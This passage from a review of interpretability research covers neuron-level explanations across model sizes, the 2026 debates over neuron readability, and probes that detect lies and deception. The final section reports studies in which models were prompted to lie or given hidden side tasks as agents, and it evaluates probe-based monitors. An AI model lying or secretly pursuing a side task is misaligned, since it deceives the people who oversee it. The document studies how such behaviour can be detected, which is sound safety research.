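Neurons may also have been the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction in layer 10, asked GPT-4 to explain it, adjusted the direction to better match the simulation, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The subject model and GPT-4 were the same as before, so the low neuron scores don't mean that the layer contained nothing GPT-4 could explain. But the procedure searches for directions that are easy to explain, and the model may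 make little use of them.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low score can come from the neuron, the explainer or the simulator. Suppose a neuron responds to five unrelated and equally common patterns, and is active on 1% of tokens, always equally strongly. If GPT-4's explanation covers only one of the five patterns and its simulation of that pattern is perfect, the correlation between simulated and actual activations is about √(1/5), or 0.45.

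Suppose that a neuron has one meaning and GPT-4 explains it correctly, but the simulator recognises only a fifth of the tokens that fit the explanation. If it makes no false predictions, the correlation is again about 0.45. Either polysemanticity or a weak simulator can therefore produce the same score, and we can't tell which is responsible from the score alone.

The fall in scores as models got larger can't come from a change of explainer, because GPT-4 did the explaining and simulating throughout. Neurons in larger models were harder for GPT-4 to describe in a short phrase and then predict, but the reason is unclear. OpenAI suggested that these neurons might respond to more unrelated things, or that each might respond to one subtle thing that GPT-4 failed to recognise. It also noted that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for. People would struggle with those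 neurons even with a better explainer.

OpenAI found that training subject models with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's total input into its output, raised the scores. The neuron's design therefore affects the scores, and low scores are not an inevitable result of size.

Explanations with high scores can also be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the highest-scoring 0.6% of the GPT-2 XL explanations and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The neurons were often active on text that didn't fit their explanations and often inactive on text that did. Intervening on the neurons also had little of the effect on the model's output that the explanations implied.

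Using GPT-4 both to explain neurons and to simulate them may have inflated some scores. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models for the two tasks, because a wrong explanation can score well if both models make the same error about a concept.

### Stronger explainers

OpenAI expected the method to keep pace with AI development because more capable models would write better explanations. This requires the gains from better explainers and simulators to outpace the losses from larger subject models. They didn't in the original experiments, where scores rose only slowly with the size of the explainer but fell steeply with the size of the subject. However, GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people, so there was room for better explanations of the same neurons.

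Some of that improvement came from changing how the explainer works. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a later system for image models that runs its own experiments by generating and editing images. For artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to ones written by people.

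*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language model agents to break a neuron's activity into separate meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions, and explain each one. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, these explanations predicted activations better than a single explanation did. At least some low scores therefore came from asking for one short description of a neuron that has several meanings.

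Using a larger explainer has helped less. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the gains from larger explainers level off. It also shows that scores depend on the simulator. The same explanations of sparse autoencoder latents scored 0.29 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator and 0.33 with a Claude model.

Other parts of the procedure can matter even more. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open model with about 50 times as many parameters. They varied the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in all four kinds of score than the autoencoder's design did.

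On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the source of the text. Drawing a new random sample from the same source left the average fairly stable but changed how individual latents ranked. The ten highest-scoring latents on one sample overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. Switching the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini changed the rankings less, but still considerably.

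These results cast more doubt on OpenAI's list of well-explained neurons than on its trend across model sizes. The list selects individual neurons for their high scores, some of which may be due to chance in the sample, while the trend compares averages over many neurons scored by the same procedure.

A scorer might also do well without using the explanation, much as people beat chance on the image task with uninformative examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies such shortcuts in the evaluation data and, as a control, trains the same scoring model with the explanation left blank. That model's accuracy can't come from the explanation.

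None of these later studies repeated OpenAI's comparison across subject models with a stronger explainer, so it is unclear how much of the decline would remain. Some researchers reported in 2026 that most neurons in a larger model are readable, but comparing newer scores with the old ones can't resolve this, because the explainer, the simulator and the text have changed along with the subject model.

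## Neurons re-examined in 2026

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, is the most optimistic of these reports. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on OpenAI's 2023 experiment, argues in it that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and attributes the low scores of 2023 to weaker tools and older models. If he is right, larger models need not be harder to read neuron by neuron, and researchers can study them without first training a dictionary.

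Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Other 2026 studies are relevant to parts of that hypothesis, and two of them measured what happens as models grow.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It counts neuron poles, and there are two of these for each neuron. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream x:

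activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so the left-hand factor acts as a gate. The right-hand factor can have either sign, so when the gate is open, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Each sign is one pole of the neuron.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By his account, the OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

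The models, tools and standards of success all differ between these figures, so we can't infer from the jump to 90% how readability changes with model size. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure a little, because a neuron that detects one thing with positive values and something unrelated with negative ones would count as two clean poles.

Cammarata reports similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and this is his most important claim for the question of diminishing returns. If the share of readable neurons stays the same from 32 billion parameters to trillions, the decline that OpenAI saw in 2023 was not a general law. But "similar" is imprecise, and Cammarata himself says that the share depends on where the auditor sets the thresholds.

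One threshold is how weak an activation to include. He describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether that is one function or several is a matter of judgement. In small samples limited to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. His tool also made mistakes in the other direction, listing some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was predicting the word "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

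Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. This explanation is more hopeful than random packing because the offshoots have a traceable history. But under either explanation, predicting when the neuron is active requires knowing everything it responds to, so its description gets longer.

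### The evidence from image models

Cammarata tested the role of size in image models more directly. He retrained InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had seemed interpretable. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer were easy to interpret.

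He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition made up for a shortage of neurons in the small networks, their individual neurons should instead have responded to unrelated things.

This tests the effect of size more cleanly than the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which mixed different architectures. But "broadly legible" is Cammarata's own judgment, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well other people did. Image classifiers are also much simpler than language models.

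*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found the opposite in AlexNet, an older image model. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata's argument about old architectures could explain this, so the result is weak evidence against a claim about modern models, but it does suggest that neurons are not guaranteed to be readable.

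### Clean neurons and superposition

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

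*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several features, from superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer could have two neurons and two features, where the first feature raises both neurons' activations and the second raises one and lowers the other. Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because the layer has a dimension for each feature.

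Readable neurons don't rule out superposition either. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all of which write to a residual stream only a few thousand numbers wide. Even if each neuron had only one function, many would have to write in the same or overlapping directions.

According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly learned copies of existing neurons. That would make a dictionary redundant for describing neurons. In a reply to Africa, J Bostock says a practical benefit is that researchers could trace circuits without training transcoders. Researchers might still want a dictionary for information that many neurons and attention heads have written to the residual stream together. The results on sparse autoencoder errors in GPT-4 and Gemma mostly concern the residual stream, so those errors may remain.

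### What happens without the weak activations

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, whereas in a dense model such as Qwen3-32B, every neuron processes every token.

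The paper lists three ways neurons could have been hopeless for interpretability: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, each might respond strongly to too many different things, or short descriptions might fail to predict their behavior.

For the first, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, for each token in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A hypothetical loss of 2.00 would rise to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average, using a geometric mean.

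The effect is fairly small, but a small rise in loss can hide a larger drop in ability, as it did when OpenAI reconstructed GPT-4's activations. The 320 strongest neurons also differ from token to token, so a neuron that the researchers removed on one token may be essential on the next. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons.

The test does support a simpler description of neurons. They have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A useful description can therefore focus on those cases and ignore weaker activity, which accounts for much of the apparent disorder.

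Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and they grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that was far more important than the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

Grouping by circuit has an advantage over grouping by text, because two texts that look unrelated may drive a neuron in the same way for the same purpose. But "one mode" then isn't the same as "one topic", so this result and Cammarata's 90% measure different things.

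### Descriptions written by agents

Researchers had already automated the writing of neuron descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an explainer model with only 8 billion parameters to write the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

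Goodfire used AI agents that also run experiments on the neurons before describing them. Tigges and colleagues tested the resulting descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire (become strongly active). The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. But random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a vague description such as "American states" would separate the two kinds of passage almost as well as an exact one. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test.

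A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of every 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, it would flag 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, but also 4,995 of the others. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would be ones that make the neuron fire.

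The simulation test is more demanding. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers put these predictions in place of the real values and measure how much of the damage from ablating the neuron they undo:

Share recovered = (damage from ablation − damage with simulation) / (most damage that could be undone)

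The simulation recovered 73% of the damage that could be undone, not 73% of all the damage. Suppose ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage, of which at most 8 can be undone. The simulation would then recover 5.8 units, or 58% of the total.

This result is still impressive compared with the 2023 simulations of GPT-2 XL. But we can't quantify the improvement, because the two tests use different measures and the newer one covers only strong activations.

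New text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely fitted the original examples. But the test can't show that a description is complete, because text about Colorado could strongly activate a neuron without revealing whether it also responds to tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues qualify their overall claim, saying that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that their picture is "not that every neuron means one thing". All these results concern one model, so they show that a fairly large model can have readable neurons, but not how readability changes with size.

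### Share and count across 23 models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the first of Goodfire's tests to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asks what share of its neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models are dense and six are mixtures of experts.

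In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Those models have about 37,000 and 1.33 million neurons, so the numbers needed are:

Smallest: 0.379 × 37,000 ≈ 14,000 neurons per token

Largest: 0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000 neurons per token

The total number of neurons rose 36-fold, while the share used by each token fell to 0.57 of its starting value. Each token therefore used about 20 times as many neurons (36 × 0.57 ≈ 20.5).

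The count rose in the other families too:

| Family | Sizes compared | Increase in parameters | Neurons per token | Increase in neurons per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

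In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. If we draw a power law between the smallest and largest models in each family, a model ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many neurons per token in Gemma 3 and 3.7 times as many in Qwen3. The other two families cover too narrow a range of sizes for this estimate to mean much. As models grow, reading every neuron that matters on a token would therefore take more resources in total, but fewer per parameter.

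The post's title is stronger than this evidence. The study counts the neurons a model needs but doesn't examine whether anyone can understand them. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, and each one could still have a simple description. Cammarata's claim is mainly about the descriptions, so both results could be right. The count does undermine the hope that a person could read the whole computation behind one token of ordinary text, even if every part were clear.

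Two details of the method probably raise the count. First, the 2.9% limit is relative to each model's own loss, so larger models, which have lower losses, are allowed a smaller absolute rise. If a smaller model had a loss of 3.0 and a larger one had a loss of 2.0, for example, their losses could rise by 0.087 and 0.058.

The method also ranks neurons by how strongly they activate. Ranking them by their influence on the output, as Arora and colleagues did for their circuits, might meet the same budget with fewer neurons.

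### The shared expert

inneratom-ai also objects to how Goodfire arrived at 92.2%. In addition to the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched, and its neurons are not part of the 4,096.

Counting them raises the share that the model keeps to about 18%. For that figure to be right, the shared expert must have roughly 510 neurons per layer, which gives:

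(320 + 510) / (4,096 + 510) ≈ 18%

Some of the shared expert's neurons are weak too, so keeping the whole expert uses more neurons than necessary. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same rise in loss. That is about 70% more than the 320 in Goodfire's headline result.

The correction is fair, but it doesn't change the main finding. The model can drop 88% of its active neurons on each token with a modest rise in loss, so it is still sparse, and sparser than the largest dense Gemma model.

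### Whether mixtures of experts are a special case

A separate worry is that Goodfire tested a kind of model whose neurons are unusually easy to read. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compares neurons in mixtures of experts with neurons in dense models using k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a property from only k neurons. If the classifier does nearly as well with one neuron as with many, the property probably has its own neuron.

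Across the twelve models in *The Expert Strikes Back*, expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than dense ones. The gap grew as the router used a smaller fraction of the experts. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. Their neurons might be readable because of the architecture, and those in a dense model of the same size might be less so.

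The router could also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that would respond to both dogs and tax law will look like a pure dog neuron if the router sends it only tokens about animals. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of expert neurons fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting tokens into groups.

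They have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not carry over. For some purposes, the distinction doesn't matter. If the router never sends tax law to the neuron, people need to understand the router but not how the neuron would respond to tax law.

The 90% figure doesn't depend on routers, because Qwen3-32B is dense. Cammarata says dense and mixture-of-experts models seem roughly similar, which is hard to reconcile with the consistent gap Herbst and colleagues found. His audit may be too coarse to detect the gap, or it may have become small in recent models.

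*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used k-sparse probing to test more than 100 features in dense models of different sizes. Larger models represented the features with fewer neurons on average, but some features did not follow this trend, and early layers combined neurons to represent many features in superposition. Whether a larger model's neurons are easier to read may therefore depend on which features and layers a researcher examines.

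### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur across separately trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons. If two models with different training data and architectures both develop a neuron for the same thing, that neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

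To find these neurons, the researchers ran two models of similar size on the same set of about 10 million tokens and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. They repeated this at increasing sizes in the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

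The number of Rosetta neurons, R, closely followed a power law in the total number of neurons, N:

R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

A model with ten times as many neurons has 3.2 to 5 times (10^0.5 to 10^0.7) as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to between 32% and 50% of what it was. Over the full range in the study, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the same law implies 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, but a share 14% to 31% as large.

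Image models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend with size, so the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to choose from. Misaligning the inputs to two trained models also removed the trend.

### Why the share might fall

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among its features. They rank features by how much each one helps to reduce loss, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s, which is high when one neuron carries that feature with little else mixed in. The network then maximises:

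Σ importance(r) × log(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN

Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature has diminishing returns, so improving a poorly isolated feature helps more than improving one that is already well isolated. The total capacity for isolation is limited to κN, so it grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that gets any. That value is importance(r) / (1 + s(r)), which gives:

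s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above the cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest

The sum of these scores is roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since the sum must equal κN, the cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features clean enough to match across models grows at the same rate, so α is 1/β. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2 down to about 1.4.

For example, if β is 2, a network with four times as many neurons isolates twice as many features. The features that the smaller network already isolated also become much cleaner, since s(r) grows roughly in proportion to N. The share of Rosetta neurons falls because only part of the extra capacity goes to new features, while the rest goes to old ones.

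The right β can reproduce any exponent below 1, so the power law alone is a weak test of this account. The account also assumes that models have more features than neurons, which Cammarata disputes. But it predicts that Rosetta neurons should become more selective as models grow while the rest stay mixed, which Dravid and colleagues could check independently of the power law.

### The growing gap between neurons

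For each neuron in a language model, the study measured the similarity between the vector the neuron writes and the vector for every token in the vocabulary. It then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is high when a few tokens stand out and zero when the similarities follow a bell curve. In Pythia, the average rose with model size among Rosetta neurons but fell among the other neurons, where it stayed near zero.

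For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared a single coherent feature. In larger models, the share of neurons that passed was higher among Rosetta neurons and lower among other neurons.

Since the other neurons make up a growing part of the model, this looks like the strongest recent evidence against Cammarata's view. But neither measure is conclusive. A neuron in a middle layer can have a clear function without promoting particular tokens, and its kurtosis would then be low. Dravid and colleagues describe both measures as proxies useful for relative trends between groups of neurons.

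A neuron can also be readable without recurring in other models. If one model has a neuron for all cars and another has separate neurons for vans and sports cars, the match may fail even though a person could understand all three. A falling share of Rosetta neurons therefore does not by itself show that the share of readable neurons is falling. The judgements by GPT-5.4 are harder to dismiss because they compare readability directly. But they concern an image model with a different architecture from the retrained InceptionV1, and Cammarata found that architecture made the difference.

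The Rosetta neurons were more specialised in larger models. Dravid and colleagues sorted the text that most activated them into five categories. The share of code and mathematics, relative to how common they are in the data, grew with the size of the Pythia model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

One of these neurons was remarkably precise. It comes from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and responds to the programming language JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages, with these results:

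| Method of selecting functions | F1 score | Perplexity on JavaScript after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Another neuron active on JavaScript | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that the method found. The last column shows how well a GPT-2 model trained on each selection predicted new JavaScript code, where lower perplexity is better. The Rosetta neuron's selection was almost as useful as the true labels.

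The other neuron had also looked like a JavaScript neuron on ordinary text, but it responded to web programming more broadly and was barely better than chance at picking out JavaScript. Its top examples made it seem much more specific than it was. The comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, in a domain with clear labels.

### What neurons add to the output

Most of these studies start from the text that activates a neuron, but two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program start from the neuron's output. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron that responds to unrelated texts might therefore be doing the same thing each time.

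Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". The tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. From the inputs alone, the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible. The automated description of what activates it, from Choi and colleagues' system, doesn't mention the name.

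Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Elie explains the calculation in *J-space, open models*. A researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages this over many texts. This average shows which tokens a given direction tends to promote.

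Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This agrees with Cammarata's small share of unexplained poles, but it doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The J-lens is also limited to what it can express as tokens.

They then moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This should make large models easier to study, because researchers who work out what an output means in one layer can reuse the answer in others.

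Making a model get a fact wrong, however, usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could make sense of them, but one neuron was rarely the whole explanation. As in the 23-model study, there may be many parts to interpret even if each one is understandable.

In the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. They did no training and chose the neurons by what activates them and what they output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

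So the neurons are useful when no labels are available, though a developer who has labels will usually get a better detector by training one. This is a good result for a method that needs no training, but it also shows that a readable neuron doesn't necessarily contain everything the model represents about a property.

### The text used for testing

All of these results depend on which text the researchers ran through the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to Goodfire's two publications. People want interpretability partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and models may show very little of it on ordinary text.

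The post suggests harder material, including patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than the simple baseline of just reading the prompt.

The objection applies to some of Goodfire's results more than others. We can learn very little about jailbreaks from a 2.9% rise in average loss, because jailbreaks would make up a tiny part of any ordinary sample. The descriptions have some support beyond the original text, since they could be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token collection, but those passages test only the role that the description already names.

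A neuron's second function is easy to miss if it is rare, because the sample may contain no example of it. A dictionary can lack a rare feature for the same reason. An agent that experiments on the neuron might still find the function, but only if it tries the right kind of text.

inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's claim with a labelling study of the 90% figure, and has invited Goodfire to respond to the first results. The choice of text will matter here too, because a study that uses only ordinary text could confirm that most neurons have one main function on such text but miss what they do on the unusual prompts that worry people most.

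## Probes for truth and deception across model sizes

A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. This avoids most of the enormous work of figuring out what every neuron does, including on unusual text. Probe scores rise with model size more often than the scores of any other post-hoc method. Much recent work on probes tries to detect when a model's statement is false or deceptive.

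### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a probability. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write it as:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is an offset, and σ converts any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels on a set of examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

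Researchers then test the probe on new examples. Many report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples higher. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor needs one to decide which responses to flag. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, therefore better reflects how the probe would perform as a monitor.

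### Qwen from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested four ordinary Qwen 2.5 models and two versions with extra training for reasoning. They gave each model exam questions with two possible answers and asked it to argue for one, sometimes the wrong one. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of each argument to predict which arguments defended a wrong answer.

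At 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion, they were right 70% to 80% of the time, and on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model they exceeded 90%. The probes were usually most accurate at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Larger models may represent deception more clearly, but the smallest models may also have had little deception to detect. If a model doesn't know which answer is right, arguing for either one is the same task, so there is no reason to expect its activations to differ. The small models also followed the instructions less well. An evaluator classified 66.5% of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that ignored the instructions, but filtering the text can't establish whether the model knew the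 right answer.

### Lies about known facts

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Did you lie?*, testing 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. To account for missing knowledge, they kept only the questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

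All four detectors tested, two of them probes, did better on more capable models. The rank correlations between detector performance and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. So the upward trend doesn't come only from small models not knowing the facts.

Capability isn't the same as size, though. The older of the two probes had these balanced accuracies (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers):

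| Family | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2B, 4B, 26B, 31B | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.86, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 27B, 35B, 122B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 |

Scores rise steadily with model size in Gemma 4 but peak at middle sizes in both Qwen families. The smallest Qwen3.5 model in the table beat Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and scored 0.84. A model's training seems to affect its score at least as much as its size does.

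One of the other two detectors uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to unrelated questions, and the second is a language model that reads the written reasoning. Neither reads activations, yet both improved too, so some of the trend probably comes from more capable models lying more consistently, which would help any detector.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, come closer to holding behaviour fixed. They studied nine models working as agents, some of which had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves. The probe compared the activations for the two answers. A judge model labelled the steps that served the side task, so an agent that ignored its secret instructions didn't count as deceptive.

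Every probe still did far worse on the smallest model in each family. This supports the idea that larger models represent the property more clearly, but a small model may also fail to understand the question. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 from 9 billion parameters up.

Kimi K3, the largest model in the study, is an exception to the good results for simple probes. A group of linear probes that each read one token at one layer had an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combine information across tokens and layers reached 0.98, so the information was still there but the simplest design recovered less of it. The designs were within 0.05 of each other on the other large models, so this gap could be specific to Kimi K3 rather than an effect of size.

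### The same fact in different words

A probe that detects truth should still work when the wording changes, and negation is a simple way to test this. A probe that has only learned to associate "Paris" with "France" would score "Paris is not in France" as true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early truth probes failed on negated statements, which led Marks and Tegmark to warn that such probes may find features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

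Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures of truth probes more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the chat version of the 70B model. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so anything better than chance passed. The newer 8B model also matched the older 13B one, so training again matters as well as size.

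Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They changed statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them or rearranging the word order. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a low score couldn't come from a probe failing to transfer. In all four model families, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar to the model.

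They also found that this decline may be steeper in larger Llama models. If so, a larger model might represent truth more clearly in ordinary sentences but lose more of that clarity in strange ones. A simpler explanation is that scores for larger models may start higher, which leaves more room for them to drop.

### Control tasks

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so every "dog" might get label 17. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

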